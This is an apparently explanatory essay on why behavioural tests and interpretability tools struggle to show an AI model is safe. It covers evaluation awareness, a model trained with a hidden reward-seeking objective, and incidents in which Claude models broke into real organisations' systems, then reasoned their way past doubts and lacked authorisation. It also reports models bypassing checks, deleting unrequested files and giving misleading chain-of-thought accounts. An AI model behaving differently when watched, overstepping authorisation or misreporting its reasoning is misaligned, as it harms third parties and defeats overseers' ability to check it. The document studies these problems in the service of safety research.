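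Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated grid containing pools of lava. One agent always avoids the lava. Another takes the safe path where it detects plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut where it doesn't. Every test layout has guardrails, and across 100,000 runs the two agents failed 0.009 and 0.008 per cent of the time. When half the layouts had no guardrails, the first agent failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the second failed 48.4 per cent of the time.

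### What clean tests do to the odds

Suppose an evaluator considers two hypotheses about a chatbot. System A is always safe. System B is safe whenever it detects a cue typical of tests, such as a self-contained question with an obvious right answer. The evaluator starts by giving B a probability of 10 per cent.

If every test contains the cue, A and B are equally certain to pass. After any number of clean tests,

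P(B | all clean) = (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 10%

The 3/n rule is no help here, because under B the tests don't resemble ordinary use.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of the tests happen to lack the cue, and that B fails half of those. B then fails 2.5 per cent of all tests, and its chance of passing 100 in a row is 0.975^100, or about 8 per cent. So

P(B | 100 clean) = (0.1 × 0.08) / (0.1 × 0.08 + 0.9) ≈ 0.9%

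A few tests without the cue can do what thousands with it can't.

| Clean tests | Chance that B passes them all | Probability of B afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000, all with the cue | 100% | 10% |
| 100, of which 5% lack the cue | about 8% | about 0.9% |
| Exactly 5, none with the cue | about 3% | about 0.3% |
| 100, of which 5% lack the cue, if B fails only one in 1,000 of those | 99.5% | about 10% |

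The last row shows that removing the cue is not enough if the failures are rare. In practice, evaluators also have to guess what the cue is. Researchers have begun to measure whether current models respond to such cues.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much a system's behaviour can differ between tests and use:

V ≤ √(2I)

Here V is the largest difference between the probability of any kind of behaviour in tests and its probability in use. I is the amount of information the system's observations carry about whether it is being tested or used.

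Suppose the only clue is a formatting habit that appears in 55 per cent of tests and 45 per cent of real requests. Then I is about 0.005 and V can be at most about 0.1. A system that misbehaved whenever the clue was missing would misbehave in 55 per cent of real uses and 45 per cent of tests, so evaluators would catch it almost at once. The limit is less reassuring for rare disasters, because evaluators would have to bring I down to 0.0000005 to guarantee that V is no more than one in 1,000, and real requests usually differ from test questions in much more than formatting.

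### Should the simpler hypothesis win?

One might object that A is simpler than B, because "safe" is a shorter description than "safe when the cue is present". Friedman would have allowed simplicity to break the tie, and an evaluator could include this preference in the starting probabilities. If each extra binary digit in a hypothesis's description halves its probability, and B needs 10 more digits than A, then B's starting probability is about one in 1,000 instead of one in 10. But passing tests with the cue present would leave it at one in 1,000, so all the added confidence in A comes from the preference for simplicity.

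The safe system isn't obviously the simpler one, either. "Keep between the guardrails" may be an easier rule to learn than "recognise lava". Machine-learning models often pick up such shortcuts, like the network that sorted cancer scans by non-medical information in the images. Santos-Grueiro adds that a short round of ordinary fine-tuning made a small language model behave differently depending on whether it was told in its instructions that it was being tested. This shows that training can easily produce such a system when the examples call for it, but not how often it would happen otherwise.

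In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski (2025) object to the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. They accept that one algorithm can be simpler than another in that it needs less computation, but they know of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. They also point out that Friedman never explained why scientists must choose a single hypothesis when they could report what each plausible one predicts.

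Missing survey data raises the same difficulty. In July 2025, about 67 per cent of the households in a major US government survey responded. Suppose that half of the respondents answer yes to a question. If everyone who didn't respond would have said no, the true share of yes answers is about 34 per cent. If they would all have said yes, it is about 66 per cent. Interviewing twice as many people at the same response rate leaves that range just as wide. Researchers can narrow it only with a different kind of data or with an assumption about the people who didn't respond.

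An evaluator who followed this advice would report that the chatbot never fails if A is true, and fails on half of all requests without the cue if B is true. A hospital could then decide whether to accept the worse case. Reporting both rates is more honest than reporting a single figure, but it still requires judgement. If the evaluator admitted every conceivable hypothesis, every system's possible failure rate would range from zero to 100 per cent, and nobody could use any of them. Someone has to decide which hypotheses are plausible, and people appeal to simplicity partly to help them decide.

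In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour isn't enough to identify what the agent wants. They treated behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a goal and a way of pursuing it. Someone who loses every game of chess may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose. An agent that always takes the action with the highest value of R makes the same choices as one that always takes the action with the lowest value of −R, and the two descriptions are almost equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that there are always absurd combinations of goal and method that fit the behaviour and are not much more complex than the simplest combination that fits.

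This result is stronger than Santos-Grueiro's in one way, because the rival hypotheses agree about everything the agent does, inside and outside the tests. That agreement also makes the result matter less to someone who only wants to know whether a chatbot will refuse the next dangerous request. It matters more to someone predicting what the chatbot would do if its developers made it much more capable, since a bad player who wants to win and a good player who wants to lose would play very differently after such a change.

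### Is this only underdetermination again?

Another objection is that the theorem merely restates underdetermination. This is nearly right as a point of logic. The third assumption supplies two hypotheses that agree on every test and differ elsewhere, and the theorem concludes that the tests can't separate them. The proof would still work if the system's behaviour didn't depend on whether it was being tested. Santos-Grueiro accepts that the result is a form of underdetermination, but argues that AI evaluation differs from ordinary science because the test itself can affect the behaviour it is meant to measure.

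Jupiter moved in the same way whether or not a Babylonian was recording it, so a new observation had a fair chance of exposing a bad rule. But if a chatbot reacts to a cue that every test contains, more tests of the same sort cannot reveal this. The Lucas critique describes a similar problem for economists who rely on data from an old policy. An evaluator who suspects a system like B should therefore look for the cue and remove it rather than run another thousand standard questions.

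Santos-Grueiro also suggests recording more than the outputs. Suppose A and B would refuse a request in the same words, but B would first check for the cue. Their activations might then differ, and a record of those activations could separate the two hypotheses. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that existing tools can do this reliably. An evaluator would also have to show that the difference was harmful, because two equally safe systems can reach the same answer by different routes, as Block's humans and Martians do.

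## What does looking inside an AI system add?

Looking inside an AI system adds evidence about why it behaves as it does, and this evidence can separate hypotheses that predict the same answer on every test. So far it has mostly given researchers good leads. The tools miss some features of the system and sometimes show features that aren't there, so researchers still have to check an internal explanation by testing its predictions.

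Hausman's car buyer could ask a mechanic to look under the hood, and the company that runs a language model can similarly record every number the model computes. But nobody designed those numbers to be read, and there is no manual for recognizing a fault in them.

### How researchers read and change activations

Interpretability is research that explains an AI system's behaviour from its internal computations. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations, often thousands long. Researchers treat this list as a point, h, in a space with one dimension for each number.

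A probe is a simple formula that reads one property from h. To build a probe for evaluation awareness, researchers can run the model on prompts that describe a test and on similar prompts that don't, and then subtract the averages:

v = average h on test prompts − average h on the other prompts

To score a new activation, they multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in v and add the results. Suppose h had only two numbers and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), so that v = (2, 0). An activation of (2.5, 4) would score 5, close to the test prompts' average score of 6, while (0.5, 4) would score only 1.

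Someone who builds a probe has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, learns its own list of properties. It is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Its training penalises it for rebuilding h inaccurately and for using many directions at once, so most of the f values are zero. Researchers call each direction a feature and choose its name by reading the passages in which its f value is highest. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the AI company Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, describes a feature that researchers had labelled "strategic manipulation". This feature became active while the model searched a computer for files about how its work would be scored.

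Probes and features work like barometers. They can show that something inside the model goes with a behaviour, but not that it causes the behaviour. To test for a cause, researchers use steering, which means changing the activations and watching the output:

h → h + αv

A positive α strengthens the property that v represents, and a negative α suppresses it. When Anthropic steered an earlier version of Mythos Preview towards "peaceful" and "relaxed", the model took more destructive actions, such as deleting files that nobody had asked it to delete. Steering towards frustration or paranoia made these actions rarer, possibly because the model also deliberated more in writing before it acted.

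Steering is a cruder intervention than the kind Woodward defined, because the added vector may change several things at once. For example, a vector made by contrasting "testing" with "conversation" can also make a model friendlier. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment with irrelevant vectors, such as one made by contrasting a train arriving at a station with a train leaving it, to see what effect adding an unrelated vector has.

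### Four teams and a planted objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a flaw planted in a language model. The researchers trained the model to do whatever it predicted an automated grader would score highly, even where the grader was wrong, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

Three of the teams had the model's weights (the values set by training) and its training data. All three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, carefully chosen prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

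This is good evidence that an auditor with more access does better, but weaker evidence about the value of activations in particular. The winning teams had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell which of the two they needed. Only one team worked from behaviour alone, and another might have succeeded. Later experiments with automated auditors suggested that the data mattered a great deal. Sparse autoencoders helped those auditors if they were trained on the same incriminating documents as the model, but not if those documents were left out of the autoencoders' training.

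### Turning activations into text

In May 2026 Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method that produces ordinary sentences instead of a list of features. The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation into text. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone.

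1. The researchers run the original model on some text and record the activation h at one token.
2. They insert h into the verbaliser's prompt in place of a word, and the verbaliser writes a description, z, of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads z, without seeing h or the original text, and outputs its estimate of the activation, AR(z).
4. The researchers measure the squared distance between h and AR(z). They adjust the reconstructor to reduce it, and reward the verbaliser for descriptions that keep it small.

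The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is the average of that squared distance:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

To see how good a given loss is, the researchers compare it with the loss from always guessing the average activation, h̄. The share of the variance explained is

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

If always guessing the average gives a loss of 0.5 and the reconstructor reduces the loss to 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The finished autoencoders reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. The unexplained 20 to 40 per cent of the variance could include what an evaluator is looking for.

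The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two copies could have developed a private code, and some early runs did produce garbled text while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both copies on summaries of text written by another model. They checked for a code by rewording the finished descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructor still did almost as well, so most of the information it used was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

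The descriptions contain invented details. One included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of a prompt that didn't contain it. Claims about the general theme of a text were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The researchers could check these claims against the original text, but they can't check claims about what the model was "thinking" in the same way. The verbaliser is also a black box itself, and its descriptions might include guesses about things h doesn't contain.

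One way to test such a claim is to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written its own, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and put both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered the model with the difference:

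Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

With enough steering, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually ended its line with "mouse" or "house". But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. The description therefore captured something that affected the rhyme, but did not fully explain how the model chose one.

A second experiment addresses the worry that the edit simply made the word "mouse" more likely. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the model's instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers much more often, though the edit had not added the word "odd". But the original behaviour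 was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the version of the model that customers use.

The descriptions also led researchers to a discovery they could check without steering. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the foreign language well before the model replied in it, as if the model had decided that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. An internal explanation had led to a prediction about facts the researchers had not yet observed, which is the kind of test Friedman wanted.

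### Returning to the planted objective

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a test of the method on the model with the planted objective, this time with an AI agent as the auditor and no access to the training data. The agent found the objective in 12 to 15 per cent of its attempts when it had a natural language autoencoder, and in under 3 per cent when it didn't, even with other interpretability tools.

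That is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85 per cent of the time on a model known to have a hidden objective. It was also helped by the choice of layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the activations from a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for the hidden objective. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned some of the model's odd behaviours but not the objective that linked them. Someone auditing a new model wouldn't know which layer to read.

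A plain text search could also work better than the autoencoder. Auditors who could search only the general text from the first stage of training often found the documents that revealed the flaw almost at once, and the autoencoder added nothing. The autoencoder is more useful when nobody has the training data or when no single document explains the flaw.

### How often models suspect a test without saying so

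Behavioural tests could not expose system B from the previous section if they all contained the cue it reacted to. Evaluators would therefore like to know whether a model suspects it is being tested, but what it writes does not always show this. In one of Anthropic's simulations, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model did not blackmail the engineer, and in one transcript its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the autoencoder's description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

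| Model | Setting | Unit counted | Share with signs of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Test for destructive actions while coding | Transcripts | 16% |
| Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test | Problems | 26% |
| Opus 4.6 | Real conversations on claude.ai | Transcripts | under 1% |
| Mythos Preview | Simulated safety audits | Model's turns | 7.6% |
| Mythos Preview | Real coding sessions at Anthropic | Model's turns | about 0.3% |

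The figures for the two models are not comparable, because the researchers counted different things. For Opus 4.6, they sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the description of any one of them suggested a test. Under this rule, false alarms at three in every 1,000 tokens would flag about 14 per cent of transcripts. The low figure for real conversations shows that false alarms were much rarer than that.

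For Mythos Preview, Anthropic read the activations at the start of each of the model's turns, after removing transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing. The activations suggested that the model suspected a test in 7.6 per cent of turns, and they were ambiguous in another 9.4 per cent. In most of the 7.6 per cent, the model did not say that it suspected a test. In one audit, a simulated customer of an illegal online market asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and gave reasons about nuclear proliferation, while the description of its activations called the exchange a "safety evaluation context".

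Nobody can directly check what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their measure against three predictions. If it tracks the model's suspicion that it is being tested, it should be higher in tests than in real use. It should rise when researchers steer the model towards "this is a test" and fall when they steer it away. It should also fall when they rewrite test questions to sound like ordinary requests. The first two predictions held. On the rewritten questions, the measure was equal or lower in all 11 tests, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

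The measure can still be too low. In the blackmail simulation, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model's text expressed suspicion, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the short passage expressing it.

Different methods also give different results for the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 compares three measures of a model's awareness that it is being tested: probes, autoencoder descriptions, and a follow-up question asking the model how likely it is that the conversation was a test. All three separated tests from real use and rose when the scenario was more suspicious, but they were only weakly correlated across the audits. Anthropic could not tell whether they capture different kinds of awareness or some of them are poor measures. Audits built from real coding sessions aroused the least suspicion, though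 two of the measures were still higher for them than for real use.

### What changed when researchers suppressed the suspicion

A model may suspect it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. To check whether suspicion affected behaviour, Anthropic suppressed three vectors related to evaluation awareness in an earlier version of Mythos Preview. The model then voiced suspicion less often and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by cooperating with harmful requests. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The model still misbehaved less than an unmodified Opus 4.6.

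*Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes two possible interpretations of such a result from Anthropic's discussion of a similar experiment on that model. The model may behave better because it classifies the request as a test, in which case the tests understate how often it will help with misuse. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises a harmful one, and it would do the same with a real request. thezvi suggests that it shouldn't be hard to find out which is right.

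Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' comparison with real use included conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as attempts to get around the model's safeguards. If Opus 4.6 recognised misuse partly by suspecting a test, signs of suspicion should have been common in those conversations too, but they were rare. This is some evidence for the more worrying interpretation, although the vectors that Anthropic suppressed may not represent quite the same thing as the descriptions.

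The experiment on Mythos 5 gave a less clear result. Anthropic used a tenth of the earlier steering strength, and only one of the three vectors clearly reduced voiced suspicion and increased misbehaviour. That vector came from prompts about an agent that acts differently when nobody is watching. Irrelevant control vectors, such as one about trains, changed misbehaviour by comparable or smaller amounts, so some of the increase may have come from steering itself, regardless of the vector's content.

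In the conversations that changed most, the model often identified the problem in its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before answering or acting) but went ahead anyway. Anthropic takes this to mean that when the model suspects that it is being tested, the suspicion helps it act on concerns more than it helps it notice them.

Suspecting that a situation is a test or fake doesn't always improve a model's behaviour, either. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an AI investigator that used an autoencoder to look for differences between what the model said and what its activations represented. It examined transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, most of them from an early version of the model. In some, the model internally treated the exchange as a test of whether it would refuse, and complied anyway.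 In others, it treated its surroundings as fake and took an unauthorised action. This is dangerous if the surroundings are real, as they were in several security tests in 2026.

The investigator also found cases in which the model reasoned at length about whether to do something harmful, although its activations suggested that it had already decided. If that is right, the chain of thought in those cases did not explain the action. An evaluator who read only the text would have relied on the model's own account of its decision, as Lester relied on managers' accounts of how they set wages.

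### Many explanations for one network

Common standards for explaining a neural network can accept more than one explanation, even when every activation is visible. Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed this in 2025 by training very small networks to compute simple logical functions, so that they could list every candidate explanation and check each one.

Researchers tried two strategies for explaining how a network works. In the first, they looked for a circuit, meaning a part of the network that reproduces the whole network's behaviour, and then worked out what it computes. They found different circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. In the second, they started with a possible algorithm and looked for activations that behave like its steps. Several algorithms matched the same network, and a single algorithm could match different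 parts of it.

An electronic circuit can have two interpretations. In a familiar example, a component's output voltage is high whenever at least one of its two inputs is high. If a high voltage means "true", the component computes "A or B". If a low voltage means "true", it computes "A and B", because its output is low only when both inputs are low. Measuring the voltages will not show which interpretation is correct.

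This is underdetermination inside the system as well as in its outputs. How much it matters depends on what the explanation is for. The two descriptions of the component agree about every voltage and every possible intervention, so an engineer can use either. Two explanations of a chatbot may instead fit the same recorded activations but predict different results if someone suppressed a feature. Researchers can then suppress that feature to find out which is right. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the system.

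### Scoring an explanation by its predictions

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turn this idea into a score. If an explanation correctly describes how a model uses its inputs, the model's outputs should be possible to rebuild from it. They study explanations of how each input affects the output, in models that work on tables of data, such as one that predicts a price from several measurements. They don't study explanations of activations, but the same reasoning applies to them.

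One common explanation is a set of partial dependence curves. The curve for an input shows the model's average output when that input has a given value and the other inputs keep the values they have in the data. Selbæk and Hammer centre each curve c on zero and add the curves up:

g(x) = a + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + cₚ(xₚ)

The constant a sets the overall level and is the only part of g fitted to the model's outputs, so a clever fitting procedure can't make up for a poor explanation. The score is the R² between g and the model's real outputs on cases that were not used to find a or the curves.

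A low R² can reveal that the curves don't explain a model, even when each curve is accurate. Suppose that a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two switches is on and 0 otherwise, and that all four combinations are equally common. The average output is ½ whether the first switch is on or off, and the same is true of the second switch. Both curves are flat, so g predicts ½ in every case and R² is zero. Even together, the curves don't show how the model works, because the effect of each switch depends on the other.

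Selbæk and Hammer prove that adding partial dependence curves together gives the best possible additive summary when the inputs are independent. This no longer holds when inputs are related, as they usually are in real data. On real datasets with related inputs, SHAP, another method that divides each prediction among the inputs, scored best.

They also damaged explanations to test whether established measures of quality would detect the damage. Two measures that reward simplicity scored the damaged explanation higher than the intact one. An evaluator who chose explanations by how simple they looked could therefore choose a worse one.

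Scoring an explanation by how well it predicts new cases has the same weakness as any other record of successful predictions. The new cases come from the same source, so a high score doesn't show that the explanation will hold after a distribution shift. An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs without describing its mechanism. The loss of a natural language autoencoder has a similar limit, since it rewards text that lets another network rebuild the activation, even if some of the text is false. Steering is a stricter test because it checks predictions about the effects of an intervention.

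### Why finding nothing proves little

In 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI, mainly because the tools are imperfect and nobody can tell what the tools have missed. A researcher may find a feature for deception and show that it works, but can't show that the network has no other way to represent deception. Nanda did not think studying behaviour would be reliable either, and recommended using interpretability as one safeguard among several.

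Some invented figures show what an imperfect detector can add. In the previous section's example, the probability of system B stayed at 10 per cent after 10,000 clean tests that all contained the cue. Suppose that an internal detector raises an alarm for 80 per cent of systems like B and for 5 per cent of safe ones. Then

P(B | alarm) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64%

P(B | no alarm) = (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

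A single internal check gives the evaluator more information than all those tests did. But suppose that the detector catches only 13 per cent of systems like B, which is about how often the auditor with the autoencoder found the planted objective. If it raises no alarm, the probability of B falls only from 10 to about 9 per cent. An alarm from such a weak detector may still be worth investigating.

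Evaluators also mostly estimate the detection rate, for now, from models with planted flaws. A flaw that arises by accident in training may look different inside the network, so a detector that finds the planted flaws could miss it. Nanda argues for combining methods for this reason, but as with the separately written aircraft programs, a combination helps most when its parts fail for different reasons.

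### What outside evaluators can see

Almost all the internal evidence about Claude described here comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the results. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company ran most of the evaluations itself and that outside testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute, ran some. The September card describes a similar arrangement. Anthropic lets outside evaluators test different versions of a model, such as one trained against harmful behaviour and one without that training. This helps them find out what the model can do, but they can run these tests entirely by sending messages and reading replies, like the team that failed in 2025.

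Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model when a company's documents are not enough to show compliance, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. It may appoint independent experts, and it can request access through the interface that software developers use or by other technical means, including source code. The Act's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show compliance, also expects evaluators to have adequate access to the model, including its activations where appropriate.

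An outsider with a legal right to a model's activations would also need its weights to repeat Anthropic's work, because a natural language autoencoder starts as two copies of the model. Training one also takes a lot of computing. For Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion weights, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. If the developer runs the tool and hands over the descriptions, the evaluator has to trust the developer's choice of layer, tokens and transcripts.

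Outsiders can do this work on models whose weights anyone can download. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and finished autoencoders for several such models, so other researchers can check the method without Anthropic's permission. But those researchers can't use the autoencoders to check what Anthropic reports about Claude, whose weights are not public.

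## Why did Anthropic change its explanation of the same recorded behaviour?

Anthropic changed its explanation because it had first relied on what its models wrote about their situation, and its later experiments did not support that account. It published the two explanations in July and September 2026. Both cover the same records of three incidents, but by September its researchers had also edited those records and rerun the models to see what they would do.

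### The July explanation

The incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find hidden information. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that built the exercises had left a connection open, and three models entered the systems of real organisations. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then recognised a real company and stopped.

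Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the false instructions had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) Anthropic already knew that Mythos 5 had briefly recognised the danger. The model wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026, the correct year.

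By 31 August, Anthropic suspected motivated reasoning and recklessness but had not worked out how much the models had known (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Its fuller account, *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*, published in September, disclosed a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, and called the models' actions misaligned. The company also conceded that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" on the basis of Claude's statements alone. Friedman had raised a similar objection to asking businessmen how they set their prices.

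### Mistake or misalignment?

Several motives could usually explain a harmful act. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, calls an act a mistake if the system did not realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if it knew it was going against the user's intent. The post lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. The behaviour looked like self-preservation, but it stopped once researchers made clear that the instruction to allow shutdown took priority over the maths.

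The related paper *Model Incrimination* recommends reading the chain of thought for possible motives, then testing them by changing the model's environment. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking sometimes bypassed an automatic check instead of fixing the errors it found. The model did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding work.

Anthropic's July explanation can be tested in the same way. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the targets were simulated, stronger evidence that they were real should have made it attack less.

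### What Mythos 5 wrote and what it answered

The chain of thought was the main evidence for the July explanation, and on the surface it supports that explanation. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 treated what it saw as part of the simulation in 72 per cent of its actions and did not address whether it was simulated in 27 per cent. It clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only three cases, or about 1 per cent.

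But a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which changing the order of multiple-choice options reduced models' accuracy by up to 36 per cent, although their reasoning never mentioned the order. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models that had relied on a hint acknowledged it less than 20 per cent of the time.

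Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have read the evidence correctly by showing each output from the incident to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the record. The fresh copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. They had a slightly easier task than the original, because the researchers asked them directly whether the system was real, while the original had been told at the start that there was no internet.

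Some invented figures show how far that assurance could excuse it. Suppose that the instructions made a simulation 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, and that each new output was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After 10 independent outputs, the odds would be

1,000 : 2¹⁰ = 1,000 : 1,024

or about even. After 20, they would be about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the real internet. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions. Many of its observations were not independent, and a very good simulation would produce similar ones, but the initial assurance could hardly justify so little doubt for so long.

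Researchers also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after it had settled on its plan, it acknowledged that it might be in up to 88 per cent of its answers. That figure later fell to nearly zero, although the evidence that the internet was real had grown. When the model admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of these cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7 per cent.

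These answers are not a reliable record of what the model believed either. When Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read, the rate of admissions rose from 13 to 27 per cent. Rewording the question also changed the answers. The contradictions show that some answers were not honest reports of a stable belief, but they don't show which ones.

### Rerunning the record with different evidence

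The most informative experiments changed what the model had seen. Researchers took the record up to a chosen action, edited the preceding output to make the internet look more real or more simulated, and let the model continue. They repeated this many times and counted how often the model went ahead with the action. This is close to an intervention in Woodward's sense, since the rest of the record stays the same.

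| Model | Change to the record | Share of reruns in which it acted against the target or outside the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs of the real internet | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | about 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | about 67% |
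| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | about 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The edits changed what Mythos 5 wrote. At the point where it was about to commit to its plan, stronger evidence raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. Suppose that the model had acted only in reruns where it did not write this. It would then have acted in 45/89, or about half, of such reruns before the edit. Afterwards only 12 per cent of reruns were of that kind, so the rate of action should have fallen to

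0.12 × 45/89 ≈ 6%

Instead it stayed at about 45 per cent. In one rerun, the model wrote that it was looking at the real site "or a very complete simulation", and continued anyway.

The plain statement did stop the model, although in 22 per cent of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So the July explanation was not entirely wrong. The model's beliefs about what was real did affect its behaviour, but it had to be nearly certain that the internet was real before it would stop. A careful person who thought there was even a 10 per cent chance of harming strangers would not have gone ahead, so "reckless" seems a fair description even if the model never fully accepted that the internet was real.

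Habit may explain part of this without any motive. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the exercise immediately before the next action, but 40 per cent of the time when three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the action. The model seems to have tended to continue what it was already doing. Each rerun also begins with a record of the model's earlier decisions, so reruns may overstate how often it would behave this way from a fresh start.

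### Why Opus 4.7 needed a different explanation

Stronger evidence that the situation was real made no difference to Opus 4.7 either, but nobody had expected it to, because the model had written from the start of the attack that the company's website was real. When asked at different points, it answered that the company was real 89 per cent of the time and that its own actions were authorised 75 per cent of the time. It usually explained that the company had probably made an arrangement with the organisers.

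If the model attacked because it thought it was authorised, evidence against authorisation should have changed its behaviour, and it did. With the notice on the company's system, the share of reruns with actions more intrusive than reading fell from about 21 to 2 per cent, and most of the remaining activity was reading. The model's response to the operator's note is weaker evidence of what it had believed, because the note was also an order, and a model could obey a new prohibition without having misunderstood its earlier permission.

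The mistake was still careless. When researchers asked Opus 4.7 who had authorised it to enter a real company's system, it conceded every time that nobody had. But in reruns, it raised the question of ownership or permission unprompted only 1.5 per cent of the time.

The research model's case shows the danger of explaining a single act. In July, Anthropic took some encouragement from the fact that its most recent model had stopped on recognising a real target, though it warned against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. When researchers later reran the model from that point for up to 10 actions, it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of reruns. If each further set of 10 actions gave it the same independent chance to stop, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43 per cent of the time:

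1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 43%

If whatever kept it going once would also keep it going the next time, it might never have stopped.

Researchers reran the exercise from the point where the same model lost its original target, adding an instruction that it could stop without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then abandoned the task within four turns every time. This counts against the idea that it wanted to attack outsiders, and suggests that pressure to finish an impossible task strongly influenced its behaviour.

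### How much the activations added

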